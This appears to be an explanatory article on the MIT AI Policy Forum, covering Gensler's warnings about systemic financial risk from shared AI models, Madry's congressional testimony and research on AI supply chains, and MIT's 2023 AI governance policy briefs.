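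Jonathan Parker of MIT Sloan moderated a panel on consumer finance with Erie Meyer, chief technologist of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; the economist Kevin Hassett; and the chief executives of the companies Stratyfy and ARTH. The organisers expected AI to give more people access to credit and asked how to prevent discrimination when a computer makes or suggests the lending decision.

Gary Gensler, who spoke at the summit as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later gave an example of why these aims can conflict. In EconoFact's *On AI in Finance* (2026), he recalled a British study that found that people who buy frozen pizza are worse credit risks. A lender could use such patterns to judge people who have never borrowed. But if members of one ethnic group happen to buy more frozen pizza, the lender would penalize that group, probably without knowing it.

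Ozdaglar moderated the last panel, on social media, with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, Martha Minow of Harvard and Alejandro Poiré of Monterrey Tec. Ozdaglar had told MIT News beforehand that reform was hard because people disagreed about what was wrong. Some think platforms do too little about misinformation and extremism, while others think they silence certain views. American law adds to the difficulty, since the First Amendment protects speech and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

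Ozdaglar nevertheless thought that governments had the tools they needed. She mentioned antitrust cases, new oversight in the UK and the EU, and proposals to tax online advertising. She blamed many of the problems, including the filter bubbles in which misinformation seems to spread faster, on the platforms' choices about their algorithms. Schmidt similarly said that platforms earn their revenue from engagement, and that "engagement comes from outrage." He wanted to let people say what they like but have algorithms promote content more selectively.

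A tax of, say, 10% on a platform's advertising revenue would give the platform no reason to rank posts differently, because the posts that earned the most before the tax would still earn the most after it. The tax could help if it were high enough to push platforms towards subscriptions, which depend less on holding people's attention for as long as possible.

### Gensler on firms that share a model

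Gensler made the most fully developed argument of the two events in his conversation with Huttenlocher. He warned that if many financial technology companies build on one AI model, that model becomes "every bit as systemically relevant as maybe a stock exchange", a remark MIT News reproduced from Politico. Vereckey reported in *SEC's Gary Gensler on how artificial intelligence is changing finance* that he also thought "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" might start in predictive data analytics.

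Gensler had worked out the argument before joining the SEC, while he taught at MIT Sloan. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), he and Lily Bailey, then his research assistant, examined what might happen as deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI, spread through finance. They expected financial firms to become more alike and more closely connected, and gaps to open in regulation.

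They described five ways this could make the financial system more fragile, which Vereckey summarised in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*. The simplest is shared data. Companies in many industries come to use the same few important data sets, such as Google's for traffic, and models trained on the same data tend to make the same predictions. Relying on the same model or judgement has a similar effect. Before the 2008 crisis, much of the financial sector depended on three credit-rating agencies to assess complicated mortgage investments, so the agencies' mistakes affected almost everyone.

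Gensler and Bailey also thought that models at different firms might start to coordinate, and that chatbots giving standard investment advice might send many customers into the same assets. The fifth problem was regulation, because lightly regulated start-ups would probably adopt deep learning faster than banks, and risky business could then move to them.

As SEC chair, Gensler (2023) said in *Isaac Newton to AI* that there might be only a few models to choose from, because AI needs so much data and computing power that large developers have an advantage. Products built on a model can also supply data that improves it, which attracts more products.

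An example with invented numbers shows why sharing matters. Ten mortgage lenders each use a model that has a 5% chance each year of wrongly predicting a crash in house prices. If the models are independent, the chance that all ten make this mistake in the same year is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. In most years, no more than one lender makes the mistake and sells its loans, and the others can buy them.

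If all ten lenders rent the same model, the chance that they all get the false warning is 5%, or one year in twenty. All ten then try to sell their loans at once and none wants to buy, so the price of the loans collapses. They also stop offering new mortgages, so fewer people can buy homes and house prices fall, as the model had falsely predicted.

An examiner visiting any one of these lenders would find the same 5% risk in both cases. Gensler made this point about regulators' model-management guidance for firms, which mainly covers risks inside each one. According to Vice, he told the Financial Times that a shared model is a "horizontal issue", whereas most financial regulation deals with individual institutions. In *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Gensler (2023) asked his fellow US regulators to consider how far firms across the financial system might depend on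 one model or data supplier.

Firms could also fail together if a shared model stopped working. In the EconoFact interview, Gensler compared this with the film *Her*, in which a man discovers that the virtual assistant he loves is also talking to thousands of other people. He said that if the assistant went offline, 8,316 banks and insurers might go offline too.

He was less clear about how to address the risk than about the risk itself. At the summit he said that finance didn't need AI-specific rules, because existing laws already protected investors and financial stability. Yet he and Bailey had written that existing regulation would probably fall short against the systemic risks of deep learning. The AI rules he proposed in 2023 dealt with a separate problem, conflicts of interest at financial firms. Regulators elsewhere have continued to study the risk, and a scientific committee of the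 European Systemic Risk Board published a report on it in 2025. *AI and Systemic Risk* (Naked Capitalism, 2025), by the same authors, includes work by Videgaray in the growing literature.

Critics questioned whether firms would end up with the same model. Institutional Investor's *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* argued that investment managers make so many of their own design decisions that their deep learning models will differ. It added that traditional quantitative investors already use much the same data and the same small set of decades-old methods, so the danger isn't specific to AI.

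*Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a paper published by the Bank of England, gives some support to Gensler. It reports that several models trained on the same data with slightly different settings gave different explanations but similar predictions, which suggests that firms could make small changes to a model and still act alike. However, managers who choose different data and goals will differ much more. The objection is therefore stronger for hedge funds that build their own models than for small lenders that rent the same product.

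The American Action Forum, a think tank, made a similar point about 2008 in *Financial Stability and AI*, noting that everyone had used the "same model" of the housing market even without AI. This supports Gensler's account of how such a crisis works but weakens the case for treating AI as a new kind of threat. The think tank also cited a review finding that technology forecasts beyond ten years were hardly better than a coin flip. Gensler's dates have changed from 2027 or 2034 at the summit to 2028 or 2032 a year later and "maybe in the 2030s" by May 2026, so they are best read as illustrations.

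In the same 2026 interview, he estimated that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance was still the older kind that looks for patterns in data. Firms can train those models themselves, so an outage at one big AI company would probably leave most of them running. But firms that buy data from the same supplier could still make the same mistake at the same time.

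## Madry's argument about AI supply chains, and how the forum ended

Gensler's warning was about finance, but Madry thought companies across the economy were coming to depend on the same AI suppliers. In a May 2022 interview with MIT News, he said outsourcing divides responsibility and creates risks where businesses interact, and he asked whether relying on a few suppliers could create "mono-cultures". In farming, a monoculture is a single crop planted over a wide area, which one disease can destroy. Madry thought the equivalent in AI might cause instability or systemic discrimination.

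### A chain of three companies

An invented example illustrates his point. A clinic subscribes to an app that writes up its doctors' appointments. The small company that sells the app built the part that summarises transcripts but rents the transcription model from a large AI developer.

A patient says she takes 15 milligrams of a drug. The recording is poor, so the transcription model writes "50" and attaches a low confidence score. The app ignores confidence scores because the developer's previous model didn't produce any. The doctor sees a tidy note listing 50 milligrams and signs it. A month later, a colleague relies on the note to write a prescription.

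The developer can point out that its model flagged the doubtful number. The software company can show that its summary matched the transcript, and the doctor can say that 50 milligrams is a normal dose. The error got through when one model's output passed to the other, so testing either model alone would probably have missed it. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that somebody was careless, and all three can make a decent case that they weren't.

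Suppose 2,000 clinics use apps built on this transcription model, and it often mishears people with a certain accent. A patient with that accent can't escape the problem by changing clinics, even to one that uses a different app. If the clinics relied on ten unrelated models, some of the models would probably make the same mistake, but she would have a fair chance of finding a clinic whose model didn't.

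### The testimony to Congress

Madry made the argument to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 8 March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. *Advances in AI* (2023), the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's official record of the hearing, shows that the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, read out an opening statement written by ChatGPT before introducing the witnesses. Eric Schmidt, who had spoken with Madry at the forum's summit, also testified.

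Madry expected that very few companies would build the large models at the top of the chain, because of the cost and skill involved, and that a great many would build products on them. In his prepared testimony, *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he noted that more than 900 organisations were already using OpenAI's models. He thanked the forum's three other leaders for their help with the text.

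Madry's main example was an employer that buys a hiring tool assembled from several suppliers' models. If the large model at its base gave lower scores to applicants from one high school, every hiring tool built on that model would probably do the same, and the school's graduates would struggle to find work anywhere. If the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law then ruled against the employer, it would be unclear whether the employer, the seller of the tool, the supplier of the data or the developer of the large model had to fix the problem. He warned that such systems might fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care."

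Companies mostly cope with layers in ordinary software, but Madry thought AI was different for technical reasons. Connecting two AI systems can change how each behaves in ways that are hard to predict. Their training data may also overlap without anyone knowing. An employer might trust a rejection more because two models agree on it, even though both learned from the same flawed records. AI developers also don't offer performance guarantees. A supplier can report that its model was right in 96% of tests, but it can't promise the same result for a customer whose applicants differ from the people in the tests.

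He was less specific about what Congress should do. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked why anyone should expect the government to do better with AI than with social media, which it had hardly regulated. Madry replied that regulation was important but that even rushed rules might come too late, so the government should start by questioning companies. According to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*, he wanted it to ask what their algorithms were for and whether anyone could explain them. Asking takes little time or effort, but in a long supply chain an official may not know which company to ask.

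### Measuring what gets lost along the chain

During 2023, Madry, Videgaray and several colleagues developed the argument in a newsletter, *Thoughts on AI Policy*. They published a dataset of AI supply chains in May, and in August Videgaray and three co-authors proposed ways to regulate AI. In September Madry and a group that included Martha Minow, a speaker at the forum's summit, wrote about how much access an auditor needs.

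Two years later, *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formalized the argument. The paper, whose six authors include Madry and Videgaray, represents the chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from it to anything built with it. In the clinic example, one arrow would run from a collection of recordings to the transcription model.

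They use the graph to define some of Madry's complaints exactly. A company usually knows its suppliers but not their suppliers, so an interaction counts as hidden if it happens further up the chain than the company can see. Control is dispersed if a supplier can change its model in a way the customer cannot reverse by adjusting its own model. A loop forms when, for example, a language model writes articles that its developer later collects as training data for the next version.

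They then studied two problems in detail. The first arises when a lender has to explain a decision that a supplier's model helped to make. They studied explanations produced by changing the inputs slightly and fitting a straight line to the resulting scores. For example, an explanation might be that an extra year in a job adds six points to an applicant's score.

A company at the end of a chain has to work this out by combining estimates. If the supplier reports that an extra year adds 2 points to a "reliability" rating, and the company finds that each point of reliability adds 3 points to its final score, then by the chain rule from calculus an extra year adds 2 × 3 = 6 points to the final score. But errors multiply too. If the correct values are 2 and 3 but the supplier estimates 2.5 and the company 3.6, their estimates are 25% and 20% too high. The result is then 9, which is 50% too high.

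Hopkins and colleagues proved a general limit on this error. In a chain of *d* models, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2))

where *E* is the expected squared error in the explanation of the first model, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the size of the explanations and how noisy they are. If *C* is 2, a chain of five models could multiply the original error by 16, before adding the second term. If *C* is below 1, the limit does not grow in this way, so a long chain is not always a bad one. It depends on how accurate each supplier's explanations are.

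They also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. For each arrangement, they compared an explanation assembled from the parts with one computed from the whole system. The two differed more as the chain became longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. A person who followed the assembled explanation also had to change their circumstances more to reverse the decision. A rejected borrower, for example, might pay off more debt than necessary.

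The networks were much simpler than commercial models, and the authors acknowledge that their training conditions were not necessarily realistic. Companies could also get round the problem by querying the supplier's model hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation, but the authors assume they would avoid this because it could raise the cost by several orders of magnitude. If so, the obstacle is partly the price, and a regulator could require suppliers to give cheap access for this purpose. The authors themselves suggest either keeping chains short or requiring more accurate explanations from suppliers as chains grow.

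Their second study looked at whether a supplier's design choices limit its customers. They trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. In the photographs, water birds appear on water twice as often as on land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. They treated the background as a stand-in for a sensitive trait such as race. They trained base models under fairness rules of varying strictness, then adjusted the last layer of each under a second rule, as a customer might.

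A customer could undo the supplier's fairness rule, but the stricter that rule had been, the more accuracy the customer had to give up to reach its own fairness target. The supplier's rule also made more difference than the customer's. In the mathematical version, undoing the supplier's rule requires large weights in the final layer, but the customer's own target limits how large those weights can be.

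Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against fairness rules, since a supplier that ignores fairness has also made a choice that affects its customers. The result may be weaker in practice because they adjusted only the last layer. A customer who retrained more of the model would have more freedom. The result still supports Madry's claim to Congress that AI components don't fit together as neatly as ordinary software.

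Neither study tests his warning about monocultures, which depends on how many products share a supplier. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on this. Cen (2025) described in a talk, also called *AI Supply Chains*, how a team at Stanford was mapping the links between companies from public sources, including filings to the US securities regulator. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a similar approach, with a short description of each relationship and exact quotations to support it. Its instructions distinguish takeovers under consideration from completed ones. Many links will probably stay undisclosed, since a small software company has little reason to announce whose model it uses.

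### Madry's move to OpenAI

Madry took leave from MIT to work at OpenAI, which had been his main example of a supplier at the top of the chain. He did so sometime between the House hearing in March 2023 and 6 December 2023, when he submitted the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI. In a talk that month, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he described preparedness as a new team he was building to track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and to help protect against them.

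CNBC reported that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to a job focused on AI reasoning and said he would still work on AI safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Madry was working on a "very important research project" and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the preparedness team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024).

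He has since left OpenAI to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a short summary of a report by The Verge. The summary is undated, but it refers to his 2024 reassignment as "last summer", which suggests he left by mid-2025. His position in 2026 is less clear, because his MIT home page still describes him as a professor of computing on leave at OpenAI and seems to be out of date.

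### The policy briefs of late 2023

While Madry was at OpenAI, two of the forum's other leaders worked on policy advice for the US government. MIT released the advice as a set of briefs on 11 December 2023 (MIT, 2023). The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MIT's Washington office led the effort. The shorter briefs in *AI Policy Briefs* cover large language models, labels for AI-generated content, AI in schools, and how AI could help workers instead of replacing them. Simon Johnson, from the forum's advisory groups, co-wrote the brief on workers.

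The main brief was *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, by Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston (2023). David Goldston directed the Washington office, and an ad hoc MIT committee advised the three. Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston proposed that if the law regulates an activity when a person does it, the same law and regulator should cover it when someone uses AI to do it. The Food and Drug Administration would therefore keep responsibility for AI that helps diagnose patients. They contrasted this with the EU's decision to write new rules for AI. The forum had also organised its work by sector, so the approach was familiar to Huttenlocher and Ozdaglar.

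For this to work, providers would have to state what a system is for before anyone uses it. That would help courts decide what the paper calls a "fork in the toaster" case, in which a user is to blame for doing something obviously unwise. A provider would usually be liable unless it could show that the user should have known better and that it could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse. A developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use, but the government could require it to disclose whether it intends the model for certain uses, such as medical advice, and to block those it does not intend.

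Huttenlocher and colleagues also discussed the supply chain, which they called an "AI stack". The provider and the user of the finished product would bear most of the responsibility, and the supplier of a component might share it if the component did not perform as promised. In the clinic example, the software company and the clinic would have to answer for the wrong dose, so the patient would at least know whom to approach first. The transcription developer could probably avoid liability, since its model had flagged the number.

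They advised companies that build on a general-purpose model to ask its developer for enforceable guarantees. Madry had told Congress nine months earlier that AI systems don't come with such guarantees, and a small software company has little power to demand them from a large developer. They partly recognised this, writing that their approach depends on buyers being able to make effective demands and enforce their contracts.

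Their proposals on auditing are stronger. Because components can interact in unexpected ways, they wanted auditors to examine the whole stack together, which could catch the ignored confidence scores in the clinic's app. An audit before launch can prevent harm, but its test data may differ from the data the system later handles. Auditors can use real cases after launch, though they may need confidential records. They thought the government could require audits for risky uses, and courts could treat a company more severely if it had skipped one. They suggested that a nonprofit, like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, or a federal agency such as NIST could set the standards.

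An obvious criticism is that rules written for people may not suit AI. Madry had made this point in his testimony, using the example of laws that require a decision-maker to give reasons. An official can ask a loan officer why she refused an application, but a chatbot asked the same question may give a fluent answer that has little to do with how it reached the decision. According to MIT EECS, Huttenlocher replied that existing regulation is a place to begin, but said, "We're not saying that's sufficient." He argued that society had already decided which human activities were risky enough to regulate, so it made sense to start with those.

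The brief allowed for this criticism. It accepted that accurate automated explanations may never be possible, and suggested stricter requirements for systems that are hard to interpret. It also said the US might need a new agency, with as narrow a remit as possible, for uses that no existing regulator covers. This reply works well for banks and hospitals, which already have experienced regulators, but is less convincing for general-purpose chatbots, where much of the work would fall to an agency that did not yet exist.

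### The end of the forum

No closing announcement for the AI Policy Forum has turned up. The best evidence that it ended is an account by the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, which describes the forum in the past tense, refers to its "tenure" and lists no event after the September 2022 summit. The account gives no closing date or reason.

The forum's name stayed in use for longer. Mace introduced Madry as its co-lead at the March 2023 hearing, and in July 2024 CNBC still listed that role among those he was on leave from at MIT. MIT's Washington office included the forum in its list of current AI policy work on a page titled *Artificial Intelligence*. The page also mentions the hearing, so someone at MIT was still promoting the forum after March 2023. This doesn't prove the forum was still active, because biographies and web pages often go years without an update. No source connects the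 forum's end with Madry's leave or with the policy briefs.

In 2026 MIT held the similarly named AI and Society Forum, but no evidence has turned up that it continued the AI Policy Forum's work.
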